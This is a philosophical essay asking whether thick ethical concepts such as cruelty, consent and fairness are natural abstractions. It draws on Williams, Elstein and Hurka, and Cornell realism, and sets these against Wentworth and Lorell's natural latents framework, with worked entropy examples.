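# Cruelty, consent and fairness: are thick ethical concepts natural abstractions?

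## What thick concepts and natural abstractions are

Thick ethical concepts, such as cruelty and generosity, are concepts that people use to describe and evaluate something at the same time. Someone who says "that was cruel" reports roughly that one creature made another suffer, on purpose or without caring, and also condemns it. The sentence has the same grammar as "that is a tree", but it is an open question whether the world determines the truth of both in the same way. Trees resembled one another before anybody had a word for them, and a visitor with no stake in human affairs could probably learn to pick them out. Acts of cruelty may form a group of that sort, or they may belong together because of human practices, which vary between societies and which people within one society argue about.

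Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, have proposed that many human concepts are natural abstractions, which are concepts that a wide range of learners would form because the structure of their environment favours it. Their usual examples are trees, dogs and the temperature of a gas. If cruelty, consent and fairness are also natural abstractions, a machine that learns enough about the world should come to have these concepts too. If they depend on contested practice, a machine might predict the weather and the stock market very well and still classify acts as cruel or not cruel in a way no human would.

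### Describing and evaluating at once

When we call an act wrong, we evaluate it but say little about what it was like. It could be a theft or a broken promise. Philosophers call concepts like "wrong" thin, and the other standard examples are "good", "bad" and "ought". "Selfish" is more descriptive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, not every bad act can count as selfish, because a selfish agent must also give himself some priority over other people. That requirement narrows the concept's extension, the set of cases it applies to.

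The moral philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He seems to have taken the word "thick" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who wrote of "thick description" and had borrowed the phrase from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle's thick description of what somebody is doing includes the intentions behind the bodily movements, while Geertz's includes what the movements mean in a particular culture. Neither man needed a thick description to be evaluative. The distinction is older than the label, since R. M. Hare had separated "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words in 1952, with examples that divide in roughly the same way as Williams's.

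Geertz's interest in culture influenced the idea of thick concepts, and the suspicion that they are local to particular cultures was there from the beginning. For example, people have a use for "chaste" only where they accept a certain kind of sexual morality, and two societies may understand courage so differently that they have two concepts of it.

Williams held that thick concepts are both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether one applies depends on how things are, and when one does apply, somebody often has a reason to do something. For example, whether a way of training dogs is cruel depends on facts about dogs and trainers, and a trainer who discovers that his method is cruel has a reason to give it up. On Williams's account, thin concepts such as "wrong" are only action-guiding. A moral realist will reject this, because if the world contains objective values, the correct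 use of "wrong" depends on how the world is just as much as the correct use of "cruel" does. The two features then no longer separate thick concepts from thin ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several other ways to draw the distinction and finds each either uninformative or committed to a contested theory. That leaves the modest idea that a thick concept somehow combines evaluation with description.

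The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reconstructs a further reason Williams had for thinking that the world guides thick concepts in particular, which is that people can be helpful advisers about them. A friend who points out that your plan would be cowardly may be telling you something you had missed. But hardly anyone accepts that abortion is wrong on the authority of a professor whose argument they could not follow. If some people are better than others at recognizing cowardice, they are presumably detecting something in the world.

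Williams thought that ethics differs from science. Scientists have at least some chance of converging on one account of the world, he argued, and the best explanation of their convergence would be that the account is correct. He thought that if ethical opinions ever converged, something other than their correctness would explain it. John McDowell and Hilary Putnam replied that science depends on a perspective too, but even if they are right, ethics is no less dependent on one. Williams's framing is useful whoever was right about physics, because it raises the questions of whether different minds converge and why they do.

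Cruelty is a standard example of a thick concept, appearing in nearly every list alongside kindness and courage.

Consent is harder to classify. A hospital can record that a patient consented to an operation as a plain fact, just as it records when she arrived. People consent to foolish or harmful things, and we can report that they did without praising anyone. That suggests that consent is an ordinary descriptive concept and that only "valid consent", consent good enough to change what others may do, is thick. But when someone signs at gunpoint, many people will refuse to call it consent at all, and they seem to be applying a standard. Consent might therefore be what philosophers call a dual character concept, which has a descriptive side and an evaluative side, so that something can meet one without meeting the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an artist.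 A man who makes sculptures for a living is an artist in one sense, but he may fail to be one in another sense if he does not do what an artist should. Similarly, the person at gunpoint may have consented in one sense but not the other. Or the word may just have two meanings, as some would say about "artist". The choice between these accounts matters because a natural abstraction might correspond to the event of agreeing without corresponding to any standard for it, and people disagree about what that standard should be.

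It is unclear how much descriptive content fairness has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts "just" and "equitable" among the thick concepts, but it also presents an analysis by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka on which "just" has little descriptive content. On their analysis, to call a distribution just is to say that it is good and that it has certain unspecified properties, which belong to it as a distribution and make any distribution that has them good. A listener learns little more than that the topic is who gets what. "Fair" seems to work in much the same way when people apply it to a division: two people can both insist on a fair split of an inheritance and want quite different splits. Some philosophers hold that thick and thin concepts differ only in degree, and on that view fairness lies towards the thin end, far from cruelty.

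### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He first proposes that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much less than a full description of the system. A gear, for example, consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting what the gearbox will do takes only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Chaos is one reason for this. In a box of bouncing balls, collisions amplify any small uncertainty until the individual positions are unpredictable, and only the few quantities that the motion conserves, such as the total energy, can still be predicted.

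He divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim just described, that small summaries are enough for predictions at a distance. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn approximately the same summaries. One can accept abstractability for gears and gases and still doubt human-compatibility for a large share of the words in the dictionary.

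Wentworth's evidence in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, is mostly indirect. A baby learns what "apple" means from one or two examples. By Wentworth's rough count, a learner with no expectations, who had to consider every possible way of sorting images into apples and non-apples, would need about two to the power of a million. So the baby must already have a short list of things that words might plausibly stand for, and natural abstractions would explain where the list comes from. This is a good argument that learners bring expectations with them, but a weaker one that they all bring the same expectations, because human babies also belong to one species and have similar brains and bodies, and an AI shares none of these with them. In 2021, Wentworth described the hypothesis as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test. The field remains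 small, with between one and ten full-time researchers according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*.

Wentworth does not expect every human concept to be a natural abstraction. He told AXRP that people may have missed the natural boundary in places, and that the sign of this would be speakers who use the same word but keep confusing one another. He distinguishes this from a concept with blurred edges. A whale has much in common with both fish and mammals, but "fish" still names a real cluster of similar animals. By that standard, a few hard cases would not show that cruelty fails to be a natural abstraction. But if two honest people could never get each other to see what they mean by "fair", that would be some evidence that the word does not name one.

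### Pointing an AI at what people value

Alignment researchers care about the hypothesis because of a difficulty that Wentworth calls the pointers problem. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains what they do observe. For example, a person infers trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches her eyes, so these are latent variables in her model of the world. *The Pointers Problem* starts from the fact that nearly everything she values is a latent variable. She wants her friends to be happy, for instance, and a miserable friend's forced smile would not satisfy her.

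Suppose an AI tries to learn a person's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. One of these worlds contains a genocide in a distant country. She will mark that world down for the genocide only if a picture shows it, such as a news photograph of a mass grave. The AI may then wrongly conclude that she prefers genocides to go unreported. It has learned about her estimate of how good the world is, but she cares about the world itself.

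Telling the AI to look past her estimates does not solve this, because the things she cares about exist first in her model. Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, for example. An AI that adopts his model of the world in order to serve him will make bad predictions, but if it keeps its own, better model, nothing in that model will correspond to "the happiness of ghosts". There is more hope for trees. Even an alien with a radically different model could notice that the pattern recurs in many places and that examining one tree tells you something about the next. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds for the things people value, those things are like trees, and an AI will have concepts that match them. Cruelty falls somewhere between these two examples.

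In Wentworth's formulation, natural abstractions are the inputs to human values, the things that people then like or dislike. A person can have the concept of a tree without caring about trees. It is much less clear that "cruel" is an input in this sense, because someone who calls an act cruel seems to have already partly evaluated it. The hypothesis could therefore be true of pain, intention and indifference without settling whether an AI with those three concepts would combine them as people do when they call something cruel.

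The literature on natural abstractions has given ethical concepts little attention. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, complains that Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell very rarely discuss anything like loyalty or goodness, although much of the debate about alignment depends on such concepts. The post's own test cases range from balls and dogs to monogamy and consciousness. One reader suggested adding honesty. Another arrived at the idea of a thick concept from the side of natural abstractions, answering that honesty is like "pest" or "contamination" in that its definition includes a judgment of good or bad, and that laying an ambush in wartime is at most an edge case of dishonesty, partly because it is sometimes a good thing to do.

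### Natural latents

The hypothesis as stated so far is loose. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review from 2023, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from any particular mathematical description of those abstractions. This is sensible, because the claim could be right even if the description turned out to be wrong. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out one such description in detail in *Natural Latents*, and it provides a definite standard for assessing thick concepts.

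Their set-up has two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. The environment gives them at least two separate pieces of evidence, the observables X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of space or two periods of time. Each agent explains the observables with their own latent variable Λ. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whatever latent Bob uses. With that guarantee, her concept can be translated into Bob's terms.

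Two conditions matter. Mediation requires that the observables be independent of one another once one knows the latent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

If a die may be loaded, early rolls help you predict later ones, but only by giving you evidence about how it is loaded. Someone who already knew exactly how the die was loaded would learn nothing about the later rolls from the early ones.

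Redundancy requires that each observable alone be enough, or nearly enough, to determine the latent:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Here H is the conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing Xᵢ. The tolerance ε is small, and zero in the exact case. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photograph of a bike cut into small patches, where any one patch shows the bike's colour. Because the condition must hold for every i, a latent that can be inferred only by pooling many weak clues does not meet it, even if it corresponds to something real.

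A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. It satisfies redundancy because you can find the temperature of the whole gas by measuring any reasonably large chunk of it. It satisfies mediation because, once you know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk gives no further information about the motion in a distant chunk. The colour of the bike satisfies redundancy but may not satisfy mediation, because neighbouring patches may also share a shadow or a scratch that the colour does not account for.

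Whether a concept is a natural latent depends on how the evidence is divided into observables. A single roll gives little information about how a die is loaded, so the loading fails redundancy badly when each roll is a separate observable. If the first 500 rolls are one observable and the next 500 are another, each half gives nearly the same estimate of the loading, which then comes close to satisfying redundancy. A claim that a concept is a natural latent is therefore incomplete without specified observables, and for "cruel" it is not at all obvious what they should be.

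The central result rests on a simple argument. Suppose Bob's latent satisfies mediation, meaning that any information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through it, and Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, meaning that one can compute it from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Alice's latent is then information that X₁ and X₂ share, so Bob's latent must contain it, and anyone who knows Bob's latent can compute Alice's.

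The argument allows for some error. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given one batch, the average remaining uncertainty about the majority in the other is about 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority.

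The converse also holds. Bob can use any latent that satisfies mediation, including X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He can use X₂ for the same reason. For Alice's guarantee to cover both choices, her latent must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. So, under the assumptions of the theorem, natural latents are exactly the ones guaranteed to translate. If both agents use natural latents over the same observables, each latent can be computed from the other, and the two concepts match up to relabelling.

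The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Both latents must satisfy mediation, so an agent whose latent leaves part of the connection between X₁ and X₂ unexplained gets no guarantee. The agents must divide the evidence into the same pieces. A natural latent must also exist, and often none does, because an exact one requires some quantity that can be computed with certainty from either observable, and the two observables must be independent given that quantity. Most importantly, Alice and Bob must already agree on the probability distribution of the observables, although they can explain it with different hidden causes.

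Agreeing on predictions is a mild requirement for temperature, since anyone with a thermometer can meet it. It is less mild for ethical concepts, and how much less depends on what counts as evidence. Two people can give the same odds that a crowd will jeer even if only one of them feels like jeering, so they don't need to share an evaluation to agree on predictions. But consider an outsider who tries to learn where a community applies the word "cruel" without sharing or entering into its evaluation. If the evidence includes people's verdicts about which acts are cruel, he meets the requirement only if he can already predict those verdicts, and some philosophers deny that he could. If the evidence excludes verdicts, agreement is easier to reach, but the latent that explains the remaining evidence may be something like "deliberate infliction of pain", which also applies to many dental procedures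 that aren't cruel. The theorem also doesn't establish which word goes with which latent. Wentworth and Lorell describe that as hard work still to be done.

There are four main positions on whether thick concepts are natural abstractions. The first is that they track patterns in the world that any capable learner would find, whatever it cared about. The second is that a thick concept combines a description with a separable evaluation, and that such a learner would find the description but have no reason to attach the evaluation. The third, held by McDowell and those who follow him, is that only an evaluative similarity unites the cases a thick concept covers, so a learner that could not enter into the evaluation, even in imagination, would see no pattern. The fourth is that the patterns are real and open to study but, like money, exist only because people keep up certain practices, and that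 a learner would find them only in human societies.

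## The view that thick concepts track patterns any capable learner would find

A child can learn the word "cruel" from a few dozen examples. She hears adults call a boy cruel for pulling the legs off spiders, or a teacher cruel for humiliating a pupil. She can then apply the word to cases nobody has shown her, such as a practical joke on a man with dementia, and most adults will agree with her. On the first of the four positions, she can do this because the cases really are alike and she has noticed how. Any other capable learner that met the same cases would notice the similarity too, whether or not it cared about the victims.

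### The argument from learning

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith use this kind of learning to argue against moral particularists, who deny that morality depends on principles. They begin with the way descriptive information changes our moral judgements. If we hear that someone broke a promise, we think the act wrong. If we then hear that breaking it saved a life, we change our minds, and if we later hear that many more people died as a result, we change them back. They are willing to accept that the same consideration can count in favour of one act and against another, but they deny that this leaves moral verdicts without any pattern.

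They were mainly concerned with thin words like "right", but the argument carries over to "cruel":

1. If two acts are exactly alike in every descriptive respect, circumstances included, then either both are cruel or neither is.
2. People learn "cruel" from a finite number of cases.
3. They go on to apply it to new cases, and they largely agree about them.
4. They could do this only if the cruel cases had something in common that a learner could pick up from the sample.
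5. Whatever the learner picks up must lie in the descriptive features of the cases.
6. So cruel acts share a descriptive pattern.

Premise 1 is an instance of supervenience, the principle that there is no moral difference without some descriptive difference. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts it, but it rules out very little by itself. Suppose that ten yes-or-no features completely describe any act, so that there are 1,024 possible acts. Supervenience allows all 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of sorting them into cruel and not cruel. A learner who has seen fifty of the acts correctly labelled still knows nothing about the rest, because any given new act is cruel in exactly half of the sortings that fit her sample. Like Wentworth's baby with the apple, she can classify new acts correctly only if she was disposed from the start to consider comparatively few sortings.

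For this reason neither side counts a bare list of descriptions and verdicts as a moral principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the usual complaints are that such a list would be massively disjunctive, include irrelevant detail and explain nothing. The pattern therefore has to come from the premises about learning.

The pattern can exist even if nobody can state it. Most English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, but few could give the rule it breaks. The pattern can also have exceptions. Mark Lance and Margaret Little compare moral generalizations to "tigers have stripes", which a stripeless tiger doesn't refute. So the difficulty of defining cruelty is weak evidence against the argument.

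Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend a related argument from moral skill. A wise person can reliably judge a wide range of unfamiliar situations. They think this is possible only if a finite number of considerations can serve as reasons, and a finite number of other factors determine, in regular ways, when they do. Critics reply that this overestimates the wise, whose skill may break down in sufficiently strange circumstances and so require much less regularity. The same reply limits what premise 3 can support. People agree about kicking dogs, but a pattern that covers every cruel act would require them to agree about cases well outside the range of their training, and how far they agree about such cases is an empirical question.

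### Could the shared pattern be evaluative?

A particularist can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, answered a similar charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He argued that even if we learn moral concepts from instances, it doesn't follow that the instances must resemble one another in a way that only a believer in principles could accept. The obvious alternative is an evaluative resemblance. The girl's cases are alike in being cruel, and she has learned to see them that way. McDowell further concluded that someone who could not enter into the evaluation would not see the resemblance at all.

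Little's examples give this reply some force. Her cases of cruelty include a kick to a dog, a joke at a thin-skinned person's expense and a forgotten party invitation, but not a doctor's painful spinal tap. It is hard to explain what the cruel acts share, and what the spinal tap lacks, without using the word "cruel". But non-evaluative words may be hard to paraphrase too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* gives the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen's example of pain. There may be no way to say what all the pains of all sentient creatures have in common except that they are pains, and that hardly makes "pain" an evaluative concept. If "cruel" is similar, our inability to paraphrase it doesn't show that the pattern is evaluative.

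It is also unclear how the girl would detect an evaluative resemblance. Her eyes and ears give her blows, tears, tones of voice and the faces of adults. If she sorts new acts correctly, her brain produces its verdicts from information of that sort. Her brain is finite, so it uses a finite procedure, which a neuroscientist could in principle describe without evaluating anything. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right at least that her verdicts can't be patternless at the descriptive level. A particularist could still insist that the true extension of "cruel" goes beyond any verdicts her brain would ever produce, but then her success in learning the word is no longer evidence about that extension.

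Jackson, Pettit and Smith also appeal to the way people argue. Someone who thinks it cruel to keep hens in small cages will compare it with a case her opponent already condemns, and the opponent will look for a relevant difference between the two. Claims about similarity are central to moral argument, but each comparison can rest on a different similarity, so the practice doesn't show that all the cases share a single one.

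The more serious gap in the argument is that a pattern people can learn may not be one that any capable learner would find. For example, two surfaces that reflect quite different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same shade of red because they affect human eyes in the same way. Children learn "red" from a few samples and agree about new ones, so premises like those above hold for red. The conclusion holds too, since we can state the pattern in physical terms, but only if we mention human eyes. A machine with other sensors would have no reason to group the surfaces as we do unless it also studied human eyes. If cruelty resembles red in this respect, the learning argument is sound but the first position is still too strong, because a learner would have to study people's reactions as well as the acts they react to.

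### Traits that hold together and explain things

The first position would be stronger with an account of what the pattern is, and the "Cornell realists", named after the university where Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon taught, have one. These moral realists hold that moral properties are natural properties, open to the same kind of investigation as biological ones.

In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), Boyd starts from kinds like biological species. The members of a species share many traits, but a member may lack almost any one of them, and there are intermediate cases that no further research would settle. The species is still a real kind because interbreeding and common descent keep the traits together, and some of the traits help to sustain others. Boyd calls such a kind a homeostatic property cluster. Its definition consists of the cluster and the mechanisms behind it, so we have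 to discover the definition by investigation, and the one in a dictionary may be wrong.

Boyd argued that moral goodness is a cluster of this sort. It consists of things such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, which satisfy important human needs. These tend to support one another, especially where people respect each other and have suitable political institutions.

One could treat cruelty the same way. The cluster might include indifference to suffering, enjoyment of power, a preference for victims who can't hit back and a readiness to invent excuses. If hurting others blunts sympathy, and blunted sympathy makes it easier to hurt the next person, these features would sustain one another, and someone who observed two of them would have grounds to expect the rest. This would explain why definitions of cruelty fail, and why forgetting an invitation is at best a marginal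 case. The account would be false if the features varied independently, because there would then be no cluster, however confidently people used the word.

The mechanisms in this account belong to the psychology of humans and perhaps other social animals, so a learner that had observed only stars would never find the cluster. Wentworth points out that people who have never encountered snow will lack the concept but will recognize snow as a distinct thing as soon as they see it. "Any capable learner" can likewise reasonably mean any capable learner with the relevant experience. This qualification weakens the view, however, if the relevant experience has to include people calling things cruel.

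Sturgeon argued that moral traits explain events. He was answering Gilbert Harman, who had used an example of cruelty to argue the opposite in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). You turn a corner, see some young people setting fire to a cat, and immediately judge that what they are doing is wrong. Harman thought that what they did and the moral outlook you brought with you fully explain your judgement, and that the wrongness itself has no part in the explanation. He contrasted this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", because she sees the trail partly because there was a proton.

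Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that we cite moral facts as causes all the time. Hitler's depravity helps explain why he had millions of people killed. Sturgeon's test is whether the event would still have happened if the moral fact had been different. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would have been a different sort of man and would not have given those orders, so his depravity passes the test. Thick terms fit this kind of explanation especially well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "Honesty engenders trust" as a commonplace example.

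A persistent doubt is that the non-evaluative facts already explain everything thick concepts are supposed to explain. Once we have said that Hitler hated certain groups, felt nothing for their suffering and had an army, "he was depraved" seems to add only our opinion of him. Sturgeon's test doesn't remove this doubt, because a mere by-product of the real cause can also pass it. For example, it may be true that there would have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen, even though the barometer didn't cause the storm.

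A Cornell realist will answer that depravity consists in the hatred and indifference, just as the temperature of a gas consists in the motion of its molecules, so it is not a by-product of them. Temperature still explains how a gas behaves, even though the motion of the molecules produces that behaviour. The higher-level description can even be more informative. If a bully's victim moves away and the bully finds another, "he is cruel" explains why the bullying continued, which a detailed account of his dealings with the first victim would not explain.

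This is a good answer, and it fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, on which a concept is worth having because it carries information from one situation to others. But it is better evidence that capable learners would find the trait than that they would find the evaluation. Someone who thinks that "cruel" picks out a purely descriptive property, and that speakers add the disapproval, can accept all these explanations.

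### The inputs to human values

As a rough first check for whether a concept is a natural abstraction, Wentworth asks whether people can usually tell what he means from a few examples, without a definition. "Cruel" seems to pass this check, which is very close to Jackson, Pettit and Smith's evidence.

Wentworth's main argument in *Alignment By Default*, a 2020 post, concerns human values in general. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, in the sense that it could predict everything they did. But one could not pick out the values in it, any more than one could pick out the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. By contrast, many neural networks trained only to predict have a single neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees. In his account, this happens because a network with limited capacity can't pass every detail around,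 so it uses summaries of whatever matters at a distance, such as "tree". He expected "human" to be another summary, and humans to "have values" in roughly the way that trees "have branching patterns", so that values would be part of the information in the "human" summary.

In that post, he gave "maybe a 70% chance" that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values, but only about a 10% chance of getting an aligned AI by this route. When a reader later cited the 70% figure, he replied that it covered the natural abstraction hypothesis together with a narrower claim, that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, and that he would now say at least 85%. He has also admitted that the post communicated the distinction poorly. His examples of inputs are trees, cars and other humans. A concept that would not qualify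 is "head or thumb but not any other body part", which we can understand but would never think of unprompted.

So the higher figure doesn't mean that Wentworth became more confident about values themselves. He has called himself agnostic about whether values are a natural abstraction, and his main reason for doubt is how much they differ across large cultural gaps. A defender might answer that such disagreements presuppose shared concepts, since two societies can disagree about how much liberty to give up for order only if both have some idea of liberty. That is a fair point, although the people who disagree are all human and most of their societies have influenced one another for centuries.

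Both percentages are one researcher's estimates, and neither is about thick concepts. His closest remark is about niceness and cooperation, which he thinks are more likely than "human values" to be natural abstractions. He isn't very confident, and he agrees with the alignment researcher Nate Soares that the human versions may be specific to an environment made up mainly of human minds. He considers it an empirical question which value-laden concepts are natural, and in which environments.

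### A cruel disposition as a latent variable

Character traits are the most promising thick concepts for this position, because a trait is supposed to appear repeatedly. We can therefore ask whether a cruel disposition would count as a natural latent over many episodes of one person's conduct. Each episode is an occasion on which the person has power over someone weaker, and we record only whether they cause pointless pain. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten has a cruel disposition, and that cruel people cause pointless pain in 30% of episodes and everyone else in 5%.

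Redundancy requires each observable alone to reveal the disposition. Single episodes fall far short of this. Our uncertainty about whether a stranger is cruel is about 0.47 bits before we observe him, and still 0.43 bits on average after one episode. Even if we see him cause pointless pain, the probability that he is cruel rises only from 10% to 40%, because ordinary people, who occasionally lapse, far outnumber cruel people.

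Let the first fifty episodes be one observable and the next fifty be the other. A cruel person will cause pointless pain about fifteen times in fifty, and anyone else two or three times. Either half of the record then leaves an average of only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether the person is cruel, so redundancy very nearly holds. The example makes the concept look better than it is by dividing people into two distinct types. If cruelty comes in degrees, people near the borderline will remain hard to classify.

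Mediation requires that, once we know a person is cruel, we learn nothing more about the second half of his record from the first. The calculation so far met this condition by assumption, since every cruel person behaved in the same way. Suppose instead that half of the cruel people work unchecked and cause pointless pain in 50% of episodes, while the other half work under a supervisor who keeps their rate down to 10%. Even if we know a man is cruel, we then learn a great deal from his first fifty episodes. If he caused pointless pain twenty-five times, we should expect about twenty-five more, and if five times, about five more. This leftover dependence amounts to almost one bit. Redundancy is also weaker, because five times in fifty is not easy to tell from two or three.

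We could restore mediation by including supervision in the latent variable, but then the variable would no longer be cruelty. Real lives also contain grudges, drink, money troubles and victims who retaliate, all of which connect one episode to another. Adding episodes to each half of the record can reduce our uncertainty about the disposition, but it never reduces the dependence that remains once we know the disposition, and often increases it. Redundancy is therefore the harder condition to meet for single episodes, but mediation is harder once the record is long enough to reveal a person's character.

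The failure of mediation matters less than it might seem, because in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem Alice's latent needs to satisfy only redundancy if Bob's satisfies mediation. Suppose Alice's latent is the cruel disposition, and Bob's model accounts for everything that connects the two halves of the record, including supervision and drink. Then anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out, to a good approximation, who is cruel, even if Bob has no separate concept of cruelty.

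The result applies better to cruel people than to cruel acts. A kind man can do one cruel thing without having a cruel disposition for his record to reveal. The example also depends on observers being able to agree about which pain was pointless. When a coach makes a child run until she is sick, one observer may record pointless pain and another may record training, perhaps because they disagree about whether it was worth it.

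## The view that only the descriptive part is natural

Two observers of the coach can agree about how far the child ran and how sick she was, and still disagree about whether the pain was pointless, because "pointless" is partly an evaluation. The second of the four positions is that thick concepts in general work this way, with a descriptive core that we can state without evaluative words and a distinct evaluation. If so, a learner could acquire the core without the evaluation. How much it would get wrong depends on whether the evaluation helps to decide which cases the concept covers.

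### Separability

Separability is the thesis that a thick concept's descriptive and evaluative components are distinct. The simplest model for it is a slur such as "Kraut", which applies to Germans and adds contempt for them. Hare thought that "rude" works similarly. Someone who rejects the evaluation can keep only the description by putting the word in scare quotes or saying it in a certain tone of voice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare conceded that languages rarely have a neutral counterpart for an ordinary thick word, but he thought one was always possible.

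Simon Blackburn argued that to criticize other people's concepts, we need to be able to separate the description from the evaluation. In his example, men who call grown women "cute" are reacting with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To object to this, we have to be able to identify the appearance and then deny that it deserves admiration. Opponents of separability reply that they can make nearly the same objection. They can agree that "cute" has to do with that general sort of appearance, and deny that any feature of that sort makes admiration appropriate, without accepting that the description and the evaluation can be completely separated.

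Hare and Blackburn held that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs, and anyone who holds that view has to separate the attitude from the description. But a philosopher can separate evaluation from description without holding it. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, point out that Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore, who thought moral judgements are beliefs about moral facts, also analysed thick concepts into thin ones plus a description.

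If "cruel" worked like "Kraut", separability would support the natural abstraction hypothesis. The description alone would determine which acts are cruel, so a learner that cared about nothing could sort acts exactly as we do, without disapproving of the cruel ones. Elstein and Hurka grant that the thick concepts of moral interest don't work like this, and that we can't determine what they apply to without making some evaluations. Critics of separability had taken this to refute it, but Elstein and Hurka reply that the critics considered only its crudest version, and they offer two other patterns of analysis.

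### Two places for the evaluation

Their analysis of "just" follows the first pattern. Under this analysis, a just distribution must have some property that concerns its shape, such as who gets how much, and this property must make any distribution that has it good.

The first condition is descriptive, and it excludes many uses of the term. Someone who calls helping a stranger "distributively just" is misusing the term, because that isn't a distribution. Someone who calls a distribution "just" on the grounds that generous people brought it about is also misusing it, because their generosity doesn't concern the distribution's shape.

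Suppose two people have earned forty coins, and one of them did three times as much of the work. An egalitarian will say the just split is twenty each, and someone who believes in desert will say it is thirty and ten. Both "equal" and "proportional to merit" satisfy the first condition, so only the second can decide between them. A learner that knew everything about the coins and the work would still need to know which property makes distributions good. This is also why the egalitarian and the believer in desert can disagree about justice. If each meant a different descriptive property by the word, they would be talking past each other.

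"Selfish" fits the same pattern when it applies to acts regardless of their motives. The descriptive part requires that the act in some way favour the agent's happiness over other people's, but people who share this description can disagree about which acts are selfish. A strict impartialist will call it selfish to take 10 units of happiness for oneself when others could have had 11. Someone who thinks people may give their own happiness some extra weight will not, though they may well agree that it is selfish to take 10 when others could have had 1,000.

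The second pattern puts a further evaluation inside the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "courageous", which comes roughly to this:

1. The agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, to himself.
2. He does so for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm.
3. Having this property makes any act good.

Suppose two men run into a burning house, one to save a child and the other to save a packet of cigarettes. Both face the same danger and know it. A learner that tracked only risks and aims would classify both men as risking their lives for something they want. The learner needs the second condition to tell them apart, and applying that condition requires knowing that a child's life is worth the risk and a packet of cigarettes is not.

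Elstein and Hurka call the evaluation in the second condition embedded and the one in the third global. We can settle the embedded evaluation without the concept of courage, since we only have to compare a good with a harm. The global evaluation requires the concept, because anyone who holds that this property makes acts good already has a view about what courage is.

One could analyse cruelty the same way. A cruel act might be one that knowingly causes suffering without a sufficient good to justify it, where doing so makes any act bad. The descriptive part is then something like "knowingly causes suffering", which also applies to many dental procedures that aren't cruel.

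### What the learner would be missing

Elstein and Hurka distinguish between the extension that a person or community intends a thick term to have, which depends on what they take to be good, and its actual extension, which depends on what really is good. A learner could in principle find out the intended extension by studying the community, although the third position places limits on this. To find out the actual extension, it would have to be right about ethics.

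Neither pattern shows that the cases lack a natural boundary. We can't discover from the meaning of "water" that water is H₂O, yet the two terms cover the same stuff. Similarly, some non-evaluative description could cover exactly the cruel acts, even if it isn't part of what "cruel" means and nobody has found it yet. That would be enough for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which requires a learner to group the same cases but not to group them under the same meaning. But on these analyses, the existence of such a description would be a substantial discovery, because the harms that no sufficient good justifies would have to resemble one another in some way that matters to a learner with no interest in justification. It isn't obvious why they would.

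### Evaluation that comes only with use

In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, Väyrynen argues that general norms of conversation best explain the connection between thick words and evaluation. Most people who call a show lewd disapprove of lewd shows, and everyone knows this. Listeners therefore take the disapproval for granted, and the speaker's main point is that the show is lewd. On this view, the word itself doesn't mean that lewd things are bad, which makes the learner's task easier.

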